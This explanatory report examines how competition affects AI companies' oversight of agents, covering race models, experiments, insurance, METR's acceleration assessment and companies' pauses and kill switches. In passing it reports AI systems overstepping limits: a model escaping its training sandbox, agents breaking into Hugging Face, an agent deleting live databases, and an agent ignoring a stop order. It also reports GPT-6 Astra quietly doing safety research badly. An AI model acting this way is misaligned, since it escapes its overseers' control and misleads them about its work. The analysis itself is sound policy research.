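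## Why would competition lead developers to supervise less?

The pressure to supervise agents less depends partly on how much work a company loses by having people review what the agents do.

### The price of review

Anthropic reports a 25% increase in code changes among business users of Auto mode. If removing approval prompts caused the whole increase, a company that kept the prompts would give up a fifth of its possible output, so ten engineers would do the work of eight. At $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year per engineer, the lost work would be worth $400,000 a year.

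The prompts would have to prevent at least that much damage to pay for themselves. With a catch rate of 13.6%, they would do so only if the agents' dangerous commands would otherwise cause losses of about $2.9 million a year. Few small companies expect losses that large, so even a careful manager might drop the prompts.

However, supervision may slow engineers down less than the 25% suggests. Anthropic doesn't say whose output it compared with that of Auto mode users, and it doesn't adjust for who chose the mode. Engineers who already shipped the most changes had the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they may have been the first to switch. Some may also have started splitting their work into smaller changes. Counting changes doesn't measure how useful they were or how long colleagues spent reviewing them.

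The finding that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions is even weaker evidence of a productivity gain. Approval prompts are interruptions, so removing them lengthens the gaps even if the agent gets no more done. Users may also have given the agent longer tasks over the same period, or switched to better models. A company could measure the gain properly by randomly assigning similar teams to different modes and comparing their finished work.

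The customers' own accounts do show that people find supervision burdensome. Vorwerck describes human review as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. At the software company Gusto, engineers were tired of prompts, and this was pushing them toward turning the checks off entirely.

A company that responds to this pressure by replacing inattentive human approval with an automated check may become both faster and safer. Auto mode's check caught 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Competition does more harm when it leads companies to drop review that software can't replace, such as asking what an ambiguous request meant, or when it leaves nobody with time to read the extra code.

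### A race that trades safety for speed

AI developers face a version of this choice with much higher stakes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The report became a journal article in 2016, and later models of AI races often start from it.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Human review of agents would count as a precaution because it slows the work and prevents some failures.

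A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity could represent the profit a company misses out on by losing.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected score would then be almost *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower's expected score is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

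*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing its place, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Safety rises to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and to 1 at an enmity of 0.2, where the race is completely safe.

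The leader can't simply be more careful. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected score of almost 0.3. It would overtake, because staying behind would give it only 0.25.

In equilibrium the follower never overtakes the leader, but the threat that it might still lowers the leader's safety. A developer that is ahead could therefore cut its oversight even if no rival has done so first. A bigger lead or less concern about who wins reduces this pressure.

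### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams, which tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the gap averages a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The effect of information is less intuitive. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

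| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, so each of *n* teams wins 1/*n* of the time, and a small cut in one team's safety adds risk in only 1/*n* of cases. The cut also improves that team's chance of winning, especially when the range of capabilities, *μ*, is narrow. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, each has less to lose from cutting safety because it will probably lose the race anyway.

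When capabilities are public, the leader cuts back on safety if it sees that a rival is close behind. However, if enmity is low and cutting corners gains a lot of ground, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

These results depend on the assumptions that the team with the highest score is certain to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider both assumptions unrealistic.

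Adding luck to the model made a small lead less valuable, so teams had less reason to cut corners for it. If luck mattered enough, the race was completely safe whatever the teams knew. At moderate levels of luck, publishing capabilities was safer than keeping them private. Public information was the most dangerous arrangement only when a small advantage nearly decided the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of this work, explains that rivals who compare their capabilities may discover a large gap between them and compete less.

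The race became more dangerous overall when losing teams could also cause disasters. Weaker teams became more careful, because their precautions now mattered even if they lost. But each team also bore less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and this effect was larger. The 2026 break-ins suggest that it is realistic to assume losing teams can cause disasters, because models from several developers got into other organizations' systems during testing, regardless of which developer was ahead at the time.

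### When rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

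The companies race when the risk is low enough, but pace themselves when it is high enough that racing would endanger their own future profits. At intermediate levels, both may race or both may pace themselves, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Danger can therefore lead companies to hold back without a government or an agreement. But the companies in the model count only their own lost profits, so they may still race when the risk to everyone else is unacceptable.

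Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can develop a model internally for months before anyone finds out, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could increase the danger because their teams learned only how close the race was. The companies Fudenberg and Koh model also learn whether a rival has abandoned restraint. Human oversight inside a company is especially hard for a rival to observe, since even after a new model goes on sale, it isn't obvious how many people reviewed its agents' work.

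In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper estimates that a common rule limiting the share of computing power the companies spend on capability research would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

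Gan's model is more useful for comparing policies than for its exact numbers. In the model, requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety research, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6% if the companies keep racing. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Each company bears only part of the harm its speed adds, and it would still lose customers by reaching the market late.

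### People in an experimental race

Models of this kind show what would happen if people followed the incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave by having pairs of online participants play companies competing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

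The winner could lose all their points in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 90% chance of a setback.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe just once, that player would win and expect about 99 points, even under the 90% maximum. If both always chose unsafe, they would tie again but expect only about 7 points each.

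People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time under both a 60% and a 90% maximum, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that they would choose it less often under 90%. A second prediction, that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose the unsafe option, also failed. The rate was 64% in a group with a 10% maximum that the researchers added later, but that group included a much larger share of South Africans, and the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for such differences between the groups.

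The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the strongest, if a participant had just chosen safe, a rival's unsafe choice in the same round raised the participant's odds of choosing unsafe next time by about 80% (a coefficient of 0.607, *p* = 0.002), enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). This result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the participant's opening choice. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimated likelihood of another unsafe choice was slightly higher for those ahead.

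These findings need a new test, because the researchers chose the analysis after their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned, even the response to a rival is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The researchers also didn't assign the rival's choices at random, so they can't show that one choice caused the next.

The experiment also has no group that developed technology without a rival, so it can't show that competition makes people less careful, only that people who are already competing may copy each other. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the winner, whereas a developer that cuts oversight may harm people outside the race.

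### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents, so how those agents respond to competition also matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice 33% of the time, compared with 56% for the human participants.

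A model's instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. Pham and colleagues had models play an executive, whom they described as either very willing to take risks or very cautious. Unsafe choices were 50 to 98 percentage points more common with the risk-taking description, depending on the model. If a prompt about bold leadership has a similar effect, a company under pressure might make its agents reckless without ordering them to be.

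But these choices may not be evidence of strategy. The researchers tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected winnings correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore give sensible-looking answers while losing track of who is ahead. The seven models in the comparison didn't take the full test, so nobody knows how well they could follow the race.

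In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is only weak evidence against the theory that more competitors increase the danger, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

### Do customers and insurers punish failures?

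One objection to race models is that careless companies lose money. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted its live databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The newest surviving copy was three months old. A company that has read about this has a selfish reason to restrict its agents, whatever its competitors do.

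Security and legal concerns keep some customers from reducing supervision, even when they want to move faster. Before Auto mode existed, Nuro's engineers disliked approving commands, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip the checks.

Insurers can add to the pressure if they make cover depend on good practice. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests AI models for weaknesses and examines clients' risk management before agreeing to insure them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis.

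Other insurers have withdrawn coverage. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard US policy wording published optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have applied to use them. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the company, which should make it more careful, but only if it notices the clause and has enough money to pay for the damage.

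Cyber insurers have moved toward covering AI, though often with low limits. A policy that pays up to $5 million might pay only $500,000 for a loss involving AI. Insurers also tend to write these policies for break-ins by intruders, so giving an agent more autonomy can reduce cover. A policy may not pay, for example, if an agent deletes records with a password its owner gave it.

An insurer has to know how much good oversight reduces losses before it can reward it with lower premiums. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that the risk is hard to price because there are few past claims. For now, an insurer can check that a company has a review process more easily than it can tell whether the reviewers catch problems.

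Investors have incomplete information too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. The disclosures covered only half of the incidents that the researchers could match to a company's filings. They covered technical failures much more often than harm to society, and seemed to catch up with the incidents only where somebody could hold the company to account.

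Markets are therefore likely to work best at preventing frequent failures with a clear victim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect rare catastrophes. As evidence, it cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe could also cost a company more than it is worth, and the threat of losing customers adds little incentive for a company that would already be bankrupt.

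### When safety improves performance

Some precautions make a company faster, contrary to the race models' assumption that precautions slow it down. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode's check blocked the commands, which prevented an accident and saved the company's own research.

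Reliable checks can also let people delegate work they would otherwise do themselves. Adobe's engineers use Auto mode for an agent that builds and verifies web pages showing prices in more than 90 countries, and the engineers review the finished changes. In cases like this, a competitor that removed every safeguard might fall behind.

This argument is convincing for precautions that prevent expensive mistakes in the company's own work. It is much weaker for human approval of individual actions, which is slow and catches few mistakes. Competition could therefore lead companies to improve automated checks while involving fewer people, with mixed results for safety. A company also gains nothing from a precaution that mainly protects strangers, unless those strangers can sue it or regulators can fine it.

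### Can talk of a race create one?

Developers often say they can't slow down because someone else would build the technology anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, disputes this account. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so expectations about the other side don't change the best choice. If racing also endangers the racer, the best choice may depend on what the rival will do.

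Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, supports the idea that talk can affect whether companies race. A company that believes its rival is racing will race too, and the rival can then cite this as proof that there was a race all along. Credible news that the rival is pacing could have the opposite effect. But when risk is low, the companies in their model race anyway, and changing the words used to describe the competition wouldn't stop them.

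There is little direct evidence of this from real people. Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment read that they were in a race for supremacy, so nobody can tell how they would have behaved with different wording. Pham and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same rules with different stories, and the share of its choices that were unsafe ranged from none to about a third. The model had poor command of the game, so the result shows that wording can affect its output but doesn't show that talk of a race affects executives.

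The financial incentives would remain even if nobody called AI development a race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that companies may have a profit motive for safety if customers or regulators demand it, but that competition can distort this incentive. It quotes OpenAI's Charter, which warns that late-stage AI development could become a competitive race that leaves too little time for precautions.

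### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also spread good practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If one company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it. If the company becomes known for acting responsibly, it attracts skilled people and its rivals have to respond.

When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that reason. He writes that after a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

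Amodei is well placed to observe this, but he also benefits if people believe it, and he doesn't say how many practices spread or how many companies adopted them. A company might also copy a rival because of a new law or an accident of its own. A better test would record when each developer adopted a practice and compare those dates with its hiring, its customers' demands and changes in the law.

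In the human experiment, participants chose the safe option more often after a rival's safe choice than after an unsafe one. This suggests that a company may encourage some restraint in others by keeping its oversight. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond only partially to one company's slower pace, and under some assumptions they may not reinforce it at all.

Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but presents a race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, so it has the same reasons as its rivals to review less and move faster.

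Pressure from job candidates and customers can spread safety practices between companies only if outsiders can see those practices. A candidate can compare two companies' published safety policies before accepting a job, but will find it much harder to learn whether the people who approve agents' actions have enough time to read them.

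## What have AI companies done about pace and oversight while competing?

People at AI companies supervise agents that help build the next agents. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. An engineer who spends the same total time reading eight times as much code has only an eighth as long for each line.

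Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. In its full form, an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement. Amodei writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to try it.

Mistakes in AI research can spread further than mistakes in other work. An agent's mistake in the web shop's checkout code leaves the shop with a faulty checkout, but a mistake in training code may carry over to the next model, which may then write more training code and check other agents' actions. Agents may also do this work badly without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research.

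As AI speeds up the rest of the work, a company also gains more by cutting human review. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend ten of them on review. Skipping the review would make the project 11% faster. If AI shortens the other 90 days to 40, the project takes 50 days, and skipping the same review would make it 25% faster.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most detailed outside estimate of AI's effect on AI research and development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

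METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

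METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. On the simplest reading of the figure, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

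Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Even an accurate answer wouldn't mean the company moves 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would only double in speed.

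People remain involved in AI research for now. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR found some signs that fully autonomous AI would soon contribute more. METR also found no clear obstacle that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder ones, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

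Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

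That second reason is plausible. The evidence that would best show the public how fast AI is improving itself could also speed up the race.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposes making companies wait after they train a significantly more capable model before they use it to improve future ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency extend it.

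Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and Anthropic may still use the model for safety work during the 14 days.

The 14-day wait gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. But no one has to approve anything, so the wait's value depends on what staff do with the time. Some problems also take longer than 14 days to understand. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents 69 days after the first note appeared on the agents' message board.

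Research continues during the wait because the company can keep using its previous model, which may be only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) both estimate how much time the wait would gain. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project.

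| Measure | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | – | – |
| 60- to 90-day wait | – | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model. The two analyses broadly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If it covered only large jumps, a company could avoid the wait by reaching the same point in several small steps.

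In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. A straight-line extrapolation from Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months.

### Calls to slow down, and the response

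Employees called for slower progress before their chief executives did. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter pressured the signers' employers but didn't commit any company to slowing down.

Amodei made his own call on September 12. He said progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

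He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

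Anthropic committed to taking only the first step, admitting embedded evaluators, on its own. These evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but admitting them doesn't slow its research. The steps that would limit everyone's pace depended on competitors and governments, as one would expect from a company that fears falling behind.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown.

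Supporting the call required nothing of the other developers, and they and Anthropic kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that one of its managers had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Fable 5.2 in November. These releases alone don't prove that anyone ignored the call, because a company can release finished models while slowing down work on the next ones. METR's estimate that Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the earlier rate in October is stronger evidence.

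The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two countries deal with an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either one builds AI.

### The White House accord

Trump didn't endorse a slowdown, but on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

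The one-page accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor.

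OpenAI staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face incident. An internal team with the authority to follow up on such warnings might have helped the company connect them.

None of the four layers limits the pace of research or requires a person to approve what an agent does. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's audit could be much weaker than another's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

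Huang had opposed the call for a slowdown, so his signature suggests that the accord posed little threat to the pace of development. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law. Until that happens, a company can still gain an advantage by spending less on its four layers than its rivals do.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

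OpenAI lost more than two weeks to the pause. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it did smaller ones, and a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. It also expanded automated monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would continue to act alone on safety while supporting shared standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

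The second pause followed a smaller failure in September. A research model found a gap in its training sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

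OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, without internet access.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. They don't show that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong, because OpenAI acted after its safeguards had failed. Its own policy also already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI has also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

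### A way to stop a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since introduced for stopping its models. Every research job gets an identification number. Before a model produces output, the software running it checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses the request, and the model can produce nothing more. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores each permission briefly to keep up with the number of requests.

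Control Room can stop an agent without its cooperation, whereas Yue's email agent kept working after she told it to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This already applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

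Control Room makes it easier to carry out a decision but doesn't help staff make one. The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. In September, staff lost much more than 35 seconds after the alert because they weren't sure what should happen.

OpenAI lets a monitoring model stop an agent's job on its own. This takes a decision away from people, but automating stops is much safer than automating approvals. Stopping a harmless job by mistake loses OpenAI some time and computing, while approving a dangerous action by mistake may cause harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI still needs its sandboxes because stopping a job can't undo what the agent has already done.

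### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if the work wasn't going well enough by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

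Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could cut its lead by nearly half.

The delay seems to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic continues other research in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

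Both views can be right. A company that delays one training run may give up much of its lead while barely changing when the technology arrives. That makes delay a poor way for one company to give the world more time, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law that applies to everyone. But if Anthropic's work in those six weeks stopped someone from stealing the model, or made the model less likely to deceive its overseers, the delay would be worth far more than the two or three days it added.

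Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* takes a more suspicious view. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October 26 stock-market filing, and Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behavior only after the shares had begun trading. The models customers were waiting for came out in the meantime. However, Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice before. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

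### What outsiders can check

Companies have given outsiders very different amounts of evidence for what they say they have done.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | Done, and partly extended for some work | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Control Room | In use for OpenAI's research | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way | Anthropic's own dates, backed by a legal filing |
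| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised as an experiment | Would need someone with inside access |
| Accord's outside audits | Promised | Each company works with its own auditor |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed | Would need a law and an enforcer |

The filing is useful evidence because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches therefore believes Anthropic postponed something. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the new run begin.

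The 14-day wait is even harder to verify, because someone would have to know when training ended, which jobs used the new model and whether each job was safety work. Safety work is often hard to distinguish from other work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment, but it also makes the model more useful for building its successor. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

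Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and it compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

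METR's earlier reviews show that outside access can reveal weaknesses in a company's evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, which its readers had no way to discover.

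The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on expected progress, not on observations of current models.

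Evaluators with this kind of access could also examine human oversight directly, for example by measuring how long staff spend on each approval or planting errors to estimate what share staff catch. Neither figure would help a rival build a better model, so a company would have little reason to redact it. The reviews published so far cover the speed of research and the quality of risk reports in much more depth than whether the people supervising agents catch mistakes.

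### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company can also plan for competition in its safety policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause that OpenAI added to its policy in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that overall risk doesn't increase.

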